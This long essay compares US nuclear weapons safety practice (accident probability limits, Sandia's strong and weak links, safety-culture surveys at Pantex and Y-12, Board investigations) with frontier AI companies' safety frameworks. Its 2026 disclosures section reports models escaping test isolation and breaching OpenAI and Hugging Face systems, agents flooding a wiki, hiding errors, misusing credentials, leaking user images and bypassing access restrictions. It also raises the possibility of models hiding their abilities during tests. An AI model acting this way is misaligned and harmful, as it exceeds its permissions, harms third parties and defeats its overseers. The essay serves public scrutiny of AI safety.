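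Officials also had to decide how many accidental explosions they could tolerate. In *Command and Control* (2013), a history of nuclear weapons accidents, the journalist Eric Schlosser describes an Army study from 1955 that compared nuclear accidents with earthquakes, floods and tornadoes. The study treated a nuclear explosion on American soil as acceptable if it happened no more often than a natural disaster that did similar damage. That meant a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for a hydrogen bomb and 1 in 125 for a smaller atomic bomb.

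In March 1968, Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, issued much stricter limits. They apply before a weapon receives the signal that prepares it to fire:

- In normal conditions, such as storage and routine transport, the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.
- In abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a plane crash, it must not exceed one in a million per weapon in each accident.

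Two months earlier, a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs had crashed near Thule in Greenland. Another B-52 had broken up over Palomares in Spain in 1966. In both accidents, high explosive in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium but did not cause a nuclear explosion. Walske's limits covered only nuclear explosions and set no limit on scattered plutonium, the harm that both accidents had caused.

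### What one in a million allows

Suppose a country has 30,000 weapons, about as many as the United States had in the late 1960s. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of exploding by accident during its lifetime, the chance of at least one explosion would be about 30,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 3 percent. The limit for normal conditions is a thousand times stricter, so the chance would be about 0.003 percent, or 1 in 33,000.

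The one-in-a-million limit applies separately to each weapon in an accident. Schlosser cites a Sandia study that found at least 1,200 weapons had been in "significant" incidents or accidents between 1950 and March 1968. If each of those weapons had only barely met the limit, the chance of a nuclear explosion would have been 1,200 ÷ 1,000,000, or about 0.12 percent. Many of the incidents were fairly mild, so the real figure would have been lower.

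None of the 1,200 weapons produced an accidental nuclear explosion, but that doesn't show they met the limit. If the chance had been 1 in 1,000 each time, there would still have been a 30 percent chance of no explosions. The record is strong evidence only against a chance worse than about 1 in 400. Engineers couldn't burn a million bombs to test the limit, so they had to examine how the weapons were likely to fail.

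### The burned circuit boards

Designers of older weapons had generally assumed that a fire would break the electrical circuits and leave the weapon harmless. At Sandia, Stan Spray and his colleagues tested this by burning and crushing components. They found that a circuit board's insulation can char into carbon, which conducts electricity. Melting solder can also join wires the designers had kept apart. A fire could therefore let current bypass a safety switch.

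Spray took burned boards to briefings to show how a circuit people had trusted might behave in a fire. Robert Peurifoy, who took charge of weapons development at Sandia in 1973, concluded that nobody could show that the older bombs met Walske's limits. In 1974 he persuaded Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, to write to federal officials. Fowler urged them to improve or retire the older weapons carried by aircraft, and to stop loading those weapons onto planes except in an emergency.

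In 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of the steps needed to explode. In a 1969 memo that Schlosser obtained, the Sandia safety engineer Parker Jones wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. The switch worked, but Spray's burned boards were a reason not to depend on a single switch in a fire.

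Peurifoy had more doubts than MacKenzie's certainty trough would predict for a senior manager. Unlike most managers, he looked closely at the test results.

Sandia's solution was a set of parts designed to fail in a particular order:

1. Engineers enclose the parts that fire the detonators in a barrier, which keeps out stray electricity from lightning or damaged wires. The protected space is called an exclusion region.
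2. Power can enter only through two tough switches, called strong links, which normally stay open. One closes when it receives a long coded pattern of electrical pulses that an accident is very unlikely to produce. In many designs, the other closes only after it senses the conditions of a real flight, such as a missile's acceleration.
3. Inside the barrier is a weak link, a part that the weapon needs in order to fire but that fails easily. It might be a capacitor that stops working at a fairly low temperature.
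4. In a fire, the weak link fails while the strong links are still holding. If the strong links fail later, the weapon can no longer fire.

Suppose each strong link has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in an accident. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million, which just meets the limit. But a fire heats both strong links, so their failures probably aren't independent, and Perrow would object to the calculation for that reason. The weak link removes much of this problem because it only has to fail before the strong links do, and engineers can test for that in a furnace.

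### Why the retrofits took years

The first bomb with the complete system entered service in 1977. In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to review the safety of the whole stockpile. They reported that only a little over half of the weapons had the system.

Schlosser gives several reasons for the delay. Retrofits were expensive, and the Air Force preferred to spend the money on new weapons. A bomb in the workshop was unavailable to a bomber crew that might have to take off within minutes of a Soviet missile launch. Some older weapons were due to be retired anyway. Commanders also worried that extra safety devices would make weapons less reliable, and they could point out that no American weapon had ever produced a nuclear explosion by accident. The Sandia engineers had to argue their case without having seen many of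 the military's accident reports.

The military's reasons had some merit. If deterrence prevented a nuclear war, grounding part of the bomber force could have been more dangerous than leaving old bombs on the planes. The Air Force particularly valued its short-range attack missile because crews would use it to destroy Soviet air defenses on the way to their targets. But in September 1980, a B-52 loaded with these missiles and old hydrogen bombs caught fire on the ground in North Dakota. It burned for about three hours, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons.

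Defense Secretary Dick Cheney removed the short-range missiles from alert bombers in June 1990, more than fifteen years after Fowler's letter. Schlosser relied heavily on Peurifoy, who remembered the dispute from Sandia's side. But the Drell panel, which had access to secret information and included Foster, a former director of Livermore, also wanted the older weapons fixed or retired.

The panel also reported that, according to new three-dimensional computer models, designers had underestimated the risk of accidental nuclear explosion in some existing warheads.

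The Navy's Trident II missile was one of the panel's main concerns. Its warheads surround a rocket motor whose fuel can detonate, and the W88 warhead contains conventional high explosive rather than a type that is much harder to set off by accident. The safer explosive is heavier, so using it would have meant a shorter range or fewer warheads on each missile. The Navy preferred to rely on careful handling, and engineers used conventional explosive again when they refurbished the W88 in the 2020s.

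Scott Sagan, a political scientist, thought the military also drew the wrong lessons from its own accidents. *The Limits of Safety* (1993) includes several cases in which safety precautions created new dangers. The bomber that crashed at Thule had been circling to watch an early-warning radar base, so that commanders could tell a broken radar from a Soviet attack. If one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, it would have looked very much like a Soviet attack on the base.

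Another of Sagan's cases happened during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring fault made the wrong alarm sound, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Sagan found that commanders tended to respond to such cases by blaming individuals or fixing one fault, and they remained confident in the system as a whole.

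### What triggers an AI company's rules

AI companies have no close equivalent to Walske's limits. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Every policy in the original 2024 version of the comparison used capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. When tests suggest that a model has reached it, the company is supposed to add safeguards. Such a threshold is closer to a measure of how much harm a model could do than of how likely that harm is.

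OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical," for a model's abilities in biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. In hacking, a model is High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. High models need safeguards before release. Critical models also need them during development, and the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards.

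OpenAI limits these rules to "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework has no threshold for help with building nuclear weapons because, OpenAI says, it can't fully study the subject without classified information.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. It has four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems that could carry out sabotage inside important organizations, and automated research. A model crosses the last threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automated research plausibly doubles the rate of AI progress. These numbers measure ability and speed and set no limit on the chance of an accident.

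Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also sorts models by their dangerous abilities. In April the company added a lower set of thresholds. According to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these require an assessment when a risk becomes significant but before it reaches the critical level. The update tightened security against insiders.

The companies do consider probability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws in California and Europe, says the company estimates the probability of harm from hacking, weapons and loss of control. The framework counts an incident with more than 50 deaths as severe, a much lower threshold than in OpenAI's voluntary rules. But its risk levels again describe what a model can do. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic judged it "very unlikely" that its models had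 severe and pervasive bad intentions that it had failed to notice, but it didn't give a number for that judgment.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' rules against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent for stating how much risk it would accept. The researchers objected that an outsider can't tell from words like "acceptable" whether a company has broken its own rule.

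The companies have a reasonable excuse for not giving a precise figure. Sandia could heat a switch repeatedly and record when it failed, but an AI company would have to estimate how many people want to make a biological weapon, how many could get around its safeguards, and what a new kind of model might do on its own. A precise figure might only hide the guesswork in those estimates. OpenAI instead treats each test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, and sometimes assumes that a model has crossed a threshold because it can't rule that out.

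### Who can stop a release

At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or an appointee makes the final decision and can act without waiting for the group. The board can reverse that decision.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide together whether to release a model. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints much of the board, only if their case for release depends heavily on competitors being just as dangerous. At Google DeepMind, an internal body must approve a written safety argument before wide release, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*.

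An ordinary engineer at these companies is in much the same position as Peurifoy, who could gather evidence and write letters but had no authority to take a bomb off a plane. Stelling and colleagues often couldn't tell who had a veto at the twelve companies.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached its own Critical threshold for hacking. Eleven days later, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

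OpenAI let some training and testing of Astra continue under its strictest security rules and kept a significant amount of other work paused. Whether this counted as halting development depends on whether those rules were good enough for a Critical model, and OpenAI made that judgment. In 2025 the company had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still promising the update when Astra arrived. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release.

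Anthropic, by contrast, said that month that its own models required no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy might have been harder to reconcile with continuing. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that the company originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The blogger Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had based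 important decisions on.

Anthropic's argument may be correct. It also resembles the reasoning of the weapons engineer who told Rosenthal that the Russians and the Chinese were building as fast as they could. Outsiders can learn less about how dangerous a company thinks its product is when its release rule depends on competitors, because the company could consider a model very dangerous and still release it.

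### What the companies disclosed in 2026

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* briefly describes the best-known incident of 2026, which happened during the company's own safety tests. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had reduced some safeguards to see their full ability. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Hundreds of AI agents coordinated on a message board to try to do better on the test, according to *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026).

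OpenAI did not disclose every incident promptly. In early September, outside researchers reported about 17,000 posts on a long-neglected German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had been involved and that it had not told the public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. OpenAI had signed a European code with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the posts didn't clearly count as either.

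Eleven days after that acknowledgment, the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with reports on six more cases. The cases included models that hid errors, misused login credentials and moved files online, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*.

Later that month, Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Her sources said most had caused no known harm outside the companies. Some came from tests in which staff tried to make the models misbehave, and some were failed attempts. But OpenAI agents had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website. OpenAI announced another pause in training its most capable models.

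In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four more kinds of misbehavior. In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In another, it got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the effects were minimal and the cases much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

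None of these numbers is an accident rate. The companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, and if 1 percent of a million runs go wrong, there will be 10,000 incidents. A company that monitors its models more closely will also find more incidents. Counts of weapons accidents also depend on what is included. The Pentagon's public list has 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980, while the Sandia study counted 1,200 weapons over a shorter period because it included weapons involved in much milder events.

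### Fixing it after release

Software companies have a large advantage over weapons laboratories because they can often fix a product while people are using it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block a dangerous request, change the model or shut it off for everyone. It can also release the model to a small group first and see what goes wrong. OpenAI changed its security within weeks of the Hugging Face incident, and it now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something worrying. In contrast, aircraft kept carrying older bombs for years after Sandia's engineers had explained their flaws. If a company can correct mistakes that quickly, it can reasonably release a product with more uncertainty than a warhead designer could accept.

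However, the release rules mostly deal with harms that a company cannot correct. OpenAI includes a danger in its main categories only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Withdrawing a model would not stop an epidemic that someone had already started with its help, and a company can't withdraw a copy that a thief has taken. Stelling and colleagues add that other industries learned safety gradually from their accidents, and a company may not get that chance if the first serious accident is global. A model might also hide its abilities during tests, so the company wouldn't know that anything needed fixing.

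Waiting until release to assess a model may also be too late. The models behind the Hugging Face attack were still being tested internally, so there was no public release to withdraw. OpenAI now wants written safety arguments before each major training run continues. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI acknowledged that these arguments would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in new ways as they become more capable.

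## Safety-culture assessments and outside inspection

A company's release rules reveal little about what its staff do when a safety concern threatens a deadline. In the US weapons complex, assessors try to find out by visiting the sites and asking people. Some assessors work for the contractor that runs the site, some for an Energy Department office separate from the program managers, and others for the Safety Board, which is outside the department.

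Safety-culture assessments mostly measure whether people feel free to raise a concern, and rarely how dangerous they think the work is, so they are better evidence of whether staff keep quiet than of how staff judge the risk. At a plant where everyone speaks up, the staff might be worried about the danger or calm about it.

### How an assessment works

Department of Energy (2012) describes the method the department used at Pantex, Los Alamos and elsewhere. Two outside specialists, Sonja Haber and Deborah Shurberg, trained the department's staff to collect the information and then analyzed it themselves.

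The assessors began with documents and organization charts, to learn who did what and how information was supposed to travel. At Pantex they then held 38 individual interviews and 44 focus groups, with 296 people in all. Most of them also rated four aspects of the workplace, such as its attention to safety. On the safety scale, a middle rating meant that managers stressed safety but made clear that production had to keep up. The assessors grouped middle ratings with the unfavorable ones.

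They also watched about 30 meetings and jobs. In one meeting, nobody discussed a rise in reports of possible warning signs about nuclear safety. A questionnaire would probably have missed that, because people can't report a trend they have stopped noticing. Vaughan described the same problem at NASA.

Finally, they sent a questionnaire to a random fifth of the staff in each work group, with a minimum of ten people per group. Of the 701 people invited, 437 answered.

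The assessors used a model by the organizational psychologist Edgar Schein, which separates an organization's visible signs, such as written policies, from the values it claims and the basic assumptions its members take for granted. A finding is more believable if the interviews, observations and questionnaire all support it.

Interviews and questionnaires don't always agree. In a project to build a new nuclear laboratory at Los Alamos, all the interviewees from one engineering subcontractor, Merrick & Company, gave the project a high rating for encouraging people to identify problems. But only 48 percent of Merrick's staff said on the questionnaire that they could openly challenge managers' decisions. The two questions were different, and the interview rating probably came from about eight people, since Merrick's interviewees completed 76 forms spread over ten scales. People may also be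 more guarded when talking to an official than when answering a questionnaire.

### What a good score can hide

The Department of Energy's *Independent Assessment of Safety Culture Survey Methods and Interpretation at the Y-12* (2024) examined how the contractor at the Tennessee uranium plant monitored its own safety culture. The contractor had not assessed the whole site for five years. It relied mainly on "floor time", in which managers watch people work and record what they see. Managers had filed most of these observations as praise or suggestions for improvement.

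Floor time may well be good for relations between managers and workers, but people often behave differently when a manager is watching, and an employee who is afraid of a manager is unlikely to tell that manager. Staff at Y-12 told the assessors that investigations of recent events had uncovered factors that nobody had noticed before.

The contractor had also surveyed its construction staff in 2023, and 254 people, or 65 percent, responded. The survey's ten questions came from an established list of safety-culture traits, but the survey team had reworded them in the project's own language and never formally checked that they still measured the same things. The contractor had not intended the short survey to cover everything. The assessors still praised it as a best practice, partly because the team had drawn on its parent company's experience and supplemented the results with interviews and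 focus groups.

The wording of a question matters because "safety" can mean several things. In a review of eight sites (Department of Energy, 2020), assessors asked 546 interviewees what safety culture meant to them, and the great majority talked about worker safety. An employee could honestly agree that safety comes first while thinking of ladders and electric shocks, without considering a nuclear accident.

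Celebrations at the sites had a similar emphasis. When assessors asked Pantex staff in 2012 about the plant's last success, the staff most often named 5 million working hours without an accident that kept someone off work. Y-12's construction group held a lunch in 2024 to mark 1 million. These are real achievements, but they are very weak evidence about the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion, which could be high or low at a site with no such accidents.

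Low response rates are another problem. The IAEA recommends that at least 70 percent of staff answer a safety-culture survey. None of the eight sites in the 2020 review reached that level, and most had rates of 50 to 60 percent. Rates were lowest where the contractor ran the survey itself, probably because staff doubted that their answers would stay confidential.

If 55 percent of a site's staff answer a safety-culture survey, and 85 percent of those say they can raise a concern without fear, the figure for the whole staff could be as low as 47 percent, if everyone who didn't answer is afraid, or as high as 92 percent, if none of them are. The true figure is presumably somewhere between, but the people most afraid of retaliation have a good reason not to answer.

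A survey's average score can hide a serious problem even when every employee responds. Sandia has about 14,200 employees. If all 50 people in one unit were too frightened to question a faulty part, the laboratory's overall score would fall by only about a third of a percentage point, though those 50 might be the only people who understand the part.

At the sites that asked, between 69 and 95 percent of employees said they could raise a concern without fear of retaliation. Only two sites reported why the other employees might be afraid. Only three of the eight organizations could show that their surveys were reliable (the same person would answer the same way twice) and valid (the questions measured what they were supposed to).

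Good results also go out of date. Accepted practice is to assess a stable workforce every two or three years, and a changing one more often. Y-12's workforce had changed a lot since 2019, and its contractor also ran Pantex, which it was about to hand over to another company. The assessors suggested a new assessment that would again combine surveys, interviews, focus groups and observation. The contractor had already hired an outside firm for a 2025 assessment.

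### Hanford and the reviews that followed

The weapons complex began to take safety-culture assessments much more seriously after trouble at Hanford, where the Energy Department is building a plant to turn radioactive waste into glass. In 2010, an engineering manager wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board that the project had removed him for raising safety issues. Investigators interviewed 45 witnesses and examined more than 30,000 pages of documents. The Board's *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2011) concluded that a "chilled atmosphere" discouraged staff from raising technical concerns, especially ones that might add cost or delay.

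The investigators also found examples of information not reaching the people who needed it. One involved deposition velocity, the speed at which airborne particles settle on the ground. The more slowly particles settle, the more of them reach people living nearby. A 2009 study by the contractor estimated the right figure for Hanford at 0.1 to 0.3 centimeters per second. Two senior federal officials testified that nobody had shared the study with them, and the department kept requiring a less cautious figure of 1.0 in its safety calculations.

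In another case, a report found that the plant's safety analyses had assumed plutonium particles that were too small. Project staff did not review the report for about six months. When they did, they initially concluded that they might no longer be able to rule out an accidental nuclear chain reaction in the plant.

An earlier Energy Department review had been more reassuring. It found that some staff feared retaliation but reported that most did not. The Board pointed out that managers had escorted employees to their interviews for that review.

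The Board asked the department to find out whether other projects had the same problem, which led to the 2012 assessments. Pantex was added late. While the reviews were under way, two Pantex employees told the Board's staff that they had suffered retaliation for raising a safety concern. The reviews elsewhere may have encouraged them to come forward, or the timing may have been coincidental.

The table gives the Department of Energy's approximate percentages for how many people in each group agreed with three statements on the questionnaire. The first four groups worked on the new laboratory at Los Alamos. The headquarters group belonged to the office that runs the department's cleanup work.

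| Group, 2012 | I can openly challenge managers' decisions | Constructive criticism is encouraged | Managers do not tolerate retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal project office, Los Alamos | 95 | 62 | 80 |
| Sargent & Lundy, subcontractor | 68 | 80 | 78 |
| Los Alamos laboratory staff | 60 | 68 | 75 |
| Merrick & Company, subcontractor | 48 | 70 | 65 |
| Cleanup headquarters | 43 | 50 | 45 |
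| Pantex | 30 | 30 | 65 |

Almost everyone at the federal office at Los Alamos felt able to challenge a decision, the best result of any workplace in the table. But more than a third did not think that anyone encouraged criticism, which was a fairly ordinary result.

Pantex's low score is hard to attribute to nonresponse alone. About 62 percent of the sample answered. Even if everyone who didn't answer felt free to challenge managers, only about 56 percent of the whole sample would feel that way.

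Fear was only part of the reason some employees at Pantex did not report problems. Most respondents agreed that managers did not tolerate retaliation, but only about 40 percent agreed that concerns were addressed once raised. Some interviewees had stopped reporting problems because nobody told them what happened next. Others expected punishment for "rocking the boat", such as a transfer or the loss of a qualification. According to interviewees, an earlier survey by the plant had found that eight in ten employees thought raising concerns would limit their careers.

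Some interviewees also described a target for keeping the number of open safety work orders low. A manager could meet it by putting a cone over a tripping hazard and closing the order.

Managers at Pantex rated the plant's safety culture more highly than other staff did. About 68 percent of the managers who completed the scale on attention to safety thought that safety was clearly a priority, compared with about 42 percent of other staff. Senior and department managers also gave higher ratings on every question about raising concerns. MacKenzie's certainty trough would predict this gap, although these questions were about whether the organization cares about safety, not whether its technology works.

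The assessors did find strengths. Almost everyone they interviewed took pride in the work, and the assessors saw careful procedures and several well-run briefings before jobs. But many people were reluctant to say that something was wrong. Although Pantex had spent years promoting the principles of high-reliability organizations, the assessors concluded that the plant had not absorbed them, in part because it communicated badly and did not learn from its mistakes.

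The federal staff who oversee the contractors had similar complaints. A study of staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration, obtained by ExchangeMonitor (2014), reported a "lack of trust" in senior leaders and a "fear of reprisal". Few people had taken part in the survey and focus groups, while many had contacted a hotline, and the study presented both facts as signs of fear. The hotline calls are reasonable evidence, but low participation is weaker evidence, since busy or bored people also ignore surveys. The agency's acting head responded by creating a position to hear employees' concerns and a system for tracking them.

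The agency and its contractors had also assessed themselves, in what a Department of Energy memo called an "unprecedented effort" at self-criticism. But the 2020 review reported that the sites' methods still varied so much that many of their conclusions were unreliable, as an independent evaluation had found in 2014.

Exchange Monitor reported that the Board closed its Hanford recommendation in July 2019, saying the department had adequately addressed the underlying causes. This was eight years after the original finding, and the department's own reviewers still described its use of safety culture as being in "the early stages of maturity".

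### Los Alamos and its plutonium building

The contractor that ran Los Alamos before 2018 lost the job after serious safety lapses that shut the laboratory's plutonium building, PF-4. Defense Daily's *GAO Finds That Los Alamos Safety Culture ‘Needs Improvement,’ According To NNSA* says that as of 2022 the new contractor had made the laboratory a little safer, but that the federal agency in charge thought there was more to do.

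In October 2025 the Board wrote to the energy secretary about gaps in a draft safety analysis for PF-4 and delays in upgrading its safety systems, including the fire alarms, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Los Alamos plutonium facility safety systems need improvement, oversight board says*. Staffing at Los Alamos drew a warning in 2026, and a study that July disputed the official estimates of a plutonium release.

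These disputes are about the size of the hazard, and a questionnaire about trust can't settle them. The staffing problem is closer to what culture assessors study. In 2012, people on the Los Alamos laboratory project had already told assessors that shortages of staff and money sometimes hurt the quality of the work. Employees who feel free to report a fault may still miss it if they have too little time to look.

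### The Sandia and Kansas City investigation

The Board's most detailed recent look at weapons engineers began in April 2024, when it received a confidential allegation about the parts that keep warheads safe while people work on them at Pantex. According to DNFSB, the allegation had four parts:

- Sandia, which designs most of these parts, had a poor safety culture, and some employees believed that managers had retaliated against them for raising concerns.
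- The Kansas City plant, which makes them, did not check their quality well enough.
- Sandia had weak procedures for deciding whether a part that missed its design requirements was still acceptable.
- Federal officials did too little to oversee any of this.

The Board opened a formal investigation in May 2024. Its staff interviewed about forty current and former government and contractor employees. Opinions were mixed, but the worst signs came from the groups at Sandia that handled engineering authorizations and measurement accuracy. Several people in those groups said that managers had retaliated against them, or that they feared retaliation. They described losing duties, getting poor performance reviews and no longer being invited to important meetings.

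Forty people are a tiny and probably unrepresentative share of the two workforces. The Board acknowledged this and recommended finding out how far the problem extended. It also explained that even a few frightened people could matter a great deal. Because the work is often classified, only a few engineers know enough to spot a problem with a particular part, and officials depend on them to mention it.

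Sandia had official channels for complaints, but several interviewees were reluctant to use them. Investigators found that the laboratory might not have properly investigated one ethics complaint about safety parts. Most interviewees didn't know about the Energy Department's program for employee concerns, and some of those who did were unwilling to use it.

At Kansas City, the investigators concentrated on gages, the instruments used to check whether a part meets its requirements. Suppose a part has to be 10.00 millimeters wide, give or take 0.05, and a gage can be wrong by 0.03. A part that measures 10.04 would pass, but its true width could be 10.07, which is too wide. Inspectors need either a better gage or a narrower range of acceptable readings.

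Without adequate technical justification, an engineering authorization had allowed the plant to use more than 300 gages that might not have met accuracy requirements. The plant had also been short of engineers to look after its gages, and prosecutors had charged one of those engineers with buying gages fraudulently. Kansas City and Sandia disagreed about what the measurement rules required. By the time the Board reported, the plant had hired more engineers and improved its procedures, but several weaknesses remained.

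The investigators found another problem that Perrow would have recognized. When a part deviated from its design in several ways, engineers sometimes approved each deviation separately, and nobody had to check formally, before the part went to Pantex, whether the deviations could cause trouble in combination. Engineers also sometimes relied heavily on the usual acceptance tests when they approved a deviation, and the Board warned that this could erode the safety margin.

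The Board found weaker checks at Pantex, which could make it more likely that a bad part would get through, but it found no immediate concern that a specific part would fail to do its safety job. Some of the allegations resembled problems that other reviewers had described in 2010 and 2020, so the Energy Department had heard about at least some of these problems before.

The Board proposed nineteen improvements. Five concerned safety culture, five measurement, four the quality of parts and five federal oversight. It gave priority to these:

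- finding out how widespread the cultural problems at Sandia were
- improving the measurement rules and settling the disagreements about them
- checking the combined effect of several deviations in one part
- relying less on existing tests as the only reason to accept a deviation
- examining why federal officials at Kansas City had not dealt with measurement problems that were already on record

A less urgent proposal was to consider recording minority opinions on engineering authorizations. An engineer's doubt would then stay on record after colleagues had approved a part.

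The Department of Energy's *Independent Assessment of Safety Culture Survey Methods and Interpretation at Sandia* (2024) covers a visit that assessors made in February 2024, two months before the allegation reached the Board. They were there to judge how the laboratory surveyed its staff, not to find out whether the staff were afraid.

### Waiting for an answer

The Board sent its findings to the energy secretary on October 17, 2025, and asked for a briefing and a written report within 180 days, or by about mid-April 2026. The Energy Department does not appear to have published a reply. It may have answered privately, since the full investigation report is not public either.

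The department has been slow to answer other requests. In April 2026, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) complained that it had received only one of five overdue items it had listed for Congress in January.

The department describes the relationship more favorably. Department of Energy (2026), a report to Congress, says the department gave the Board more than 3,000 documents in response to 181 requests and took part in 12 meetings or briefings. These figures cover the year that ended in September 2025, before the Sandia letter and most of the refusals that the Board complained about in 2026. They also don't show whether the Board got the documents it most needed.

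By July 2026, DNFSB was calling its access problems the most significant in its history. They had prevented it from reviewing the electrical testers that Pantex workers rely on to protect nuclear explosives from stray electricity, and from seeing many draft safety rules.

The agency's leaders conditionally approved a safety exemption for an underground laboratory in Nevada while the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board was still waiting for the access it needed for its review. According to the Board, the agency's own experts had concluded that an exemption was not technically justifiable. The leaders may have had reasons that the experts did not consider, but an outside inspector could have asked about those reasons before the decision.

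The Board's one remaining member, Patricia Lee, spent two decades in leadership roles at Savannah River National Laboratory, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum*. The Board therefore isn't a complete outsider. Inspectors with her kind of background know where to look for problems, but they may also share some of the assumptions of the people they inspect.

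### Grading AI companies on paper

Outside assessments of AI companies have mostly started with what the companies publish. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues also scored their twelve companies on risk culture, and eight got 10 percent or less.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also grades the companies in its AI Safety Index. It uses public evidence and a questionnaire it sends to each company. Representatives fill it in, so the answers are closer to an official statement than to a survey of staff.

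In Schein's terms, these scores cover the visible signs and the claimed values, but not the assumptions people work by. In 2012, for example, Pantex had a stop-work rule that anyone could use, an open-door policy, safety committees, a procedure for differing professional opinions and an employee concerns program. It would probably have scored well on paperwork alone, but many interviewees said people did not want to use the stop-work rule, and many had never heard of the concerns program, which had one coordinator for 3,500 employees.

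The opposite mistake is also possible with AI companies. A company whose staff argue openly with their managers could still score close to zero because it has published nothing about it. So the result for the eight companies is good evidence that they had made few public commitments on risk culture, but much weaker evidence about how their staff behave.

Published documents are still worth scoring. Anyone can check the scores, and it is easier to hold a company to a promise to protect people who raise concerns if the promise is in writing. A low score may also embarrass a company into writing a better policy. But reading published policies would not have revealed that officials at Hanford had never seen an important study. Investigators had to take sworn testimony to learn that.

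Outside groups also test the companies' models, sometimes before release. These tests examine the product, so they can reveal a dangerous ability without showing whether an engineer had noticed it earlier and kept quiet.

No outside body seems to have published a survey of safety culture among staff at a frontier AI company. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025, but it was studying how AI had changed their work. Employees' accounts to reporters such as Mills are still the closest thing to outside evidence.

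An AI company that wanted a safety-culture survey could copy much of the weapons complex's method. It would do better to have an outside firm hold the answers, particularly because a safety team may be small enough for managers to guess who said what. AI companies change quickly, so two or three years between surveys would be too long.

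## Secrecy rules and what workers are allowed to know

Colleagues, managers and inspectors can judge a hazard only if the rules let someone tell them about it. Weapons laboratories protect their secrets through criminal law, while AI companies rely mostly on contracts. Either system can leave people unaware of a danger nearby. Secrecy could also make staff more alert to danger, if they take guards and locked doors as a sign that the work is dangerous.

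### Secrets by law and secrets by contract

The Atomic Energy Act defines a category of secret information called Restricted Data. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, and the production and use of the nuclear material that goes into them. An official has to classify most other government information to make it secret, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it until officials release it. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material.

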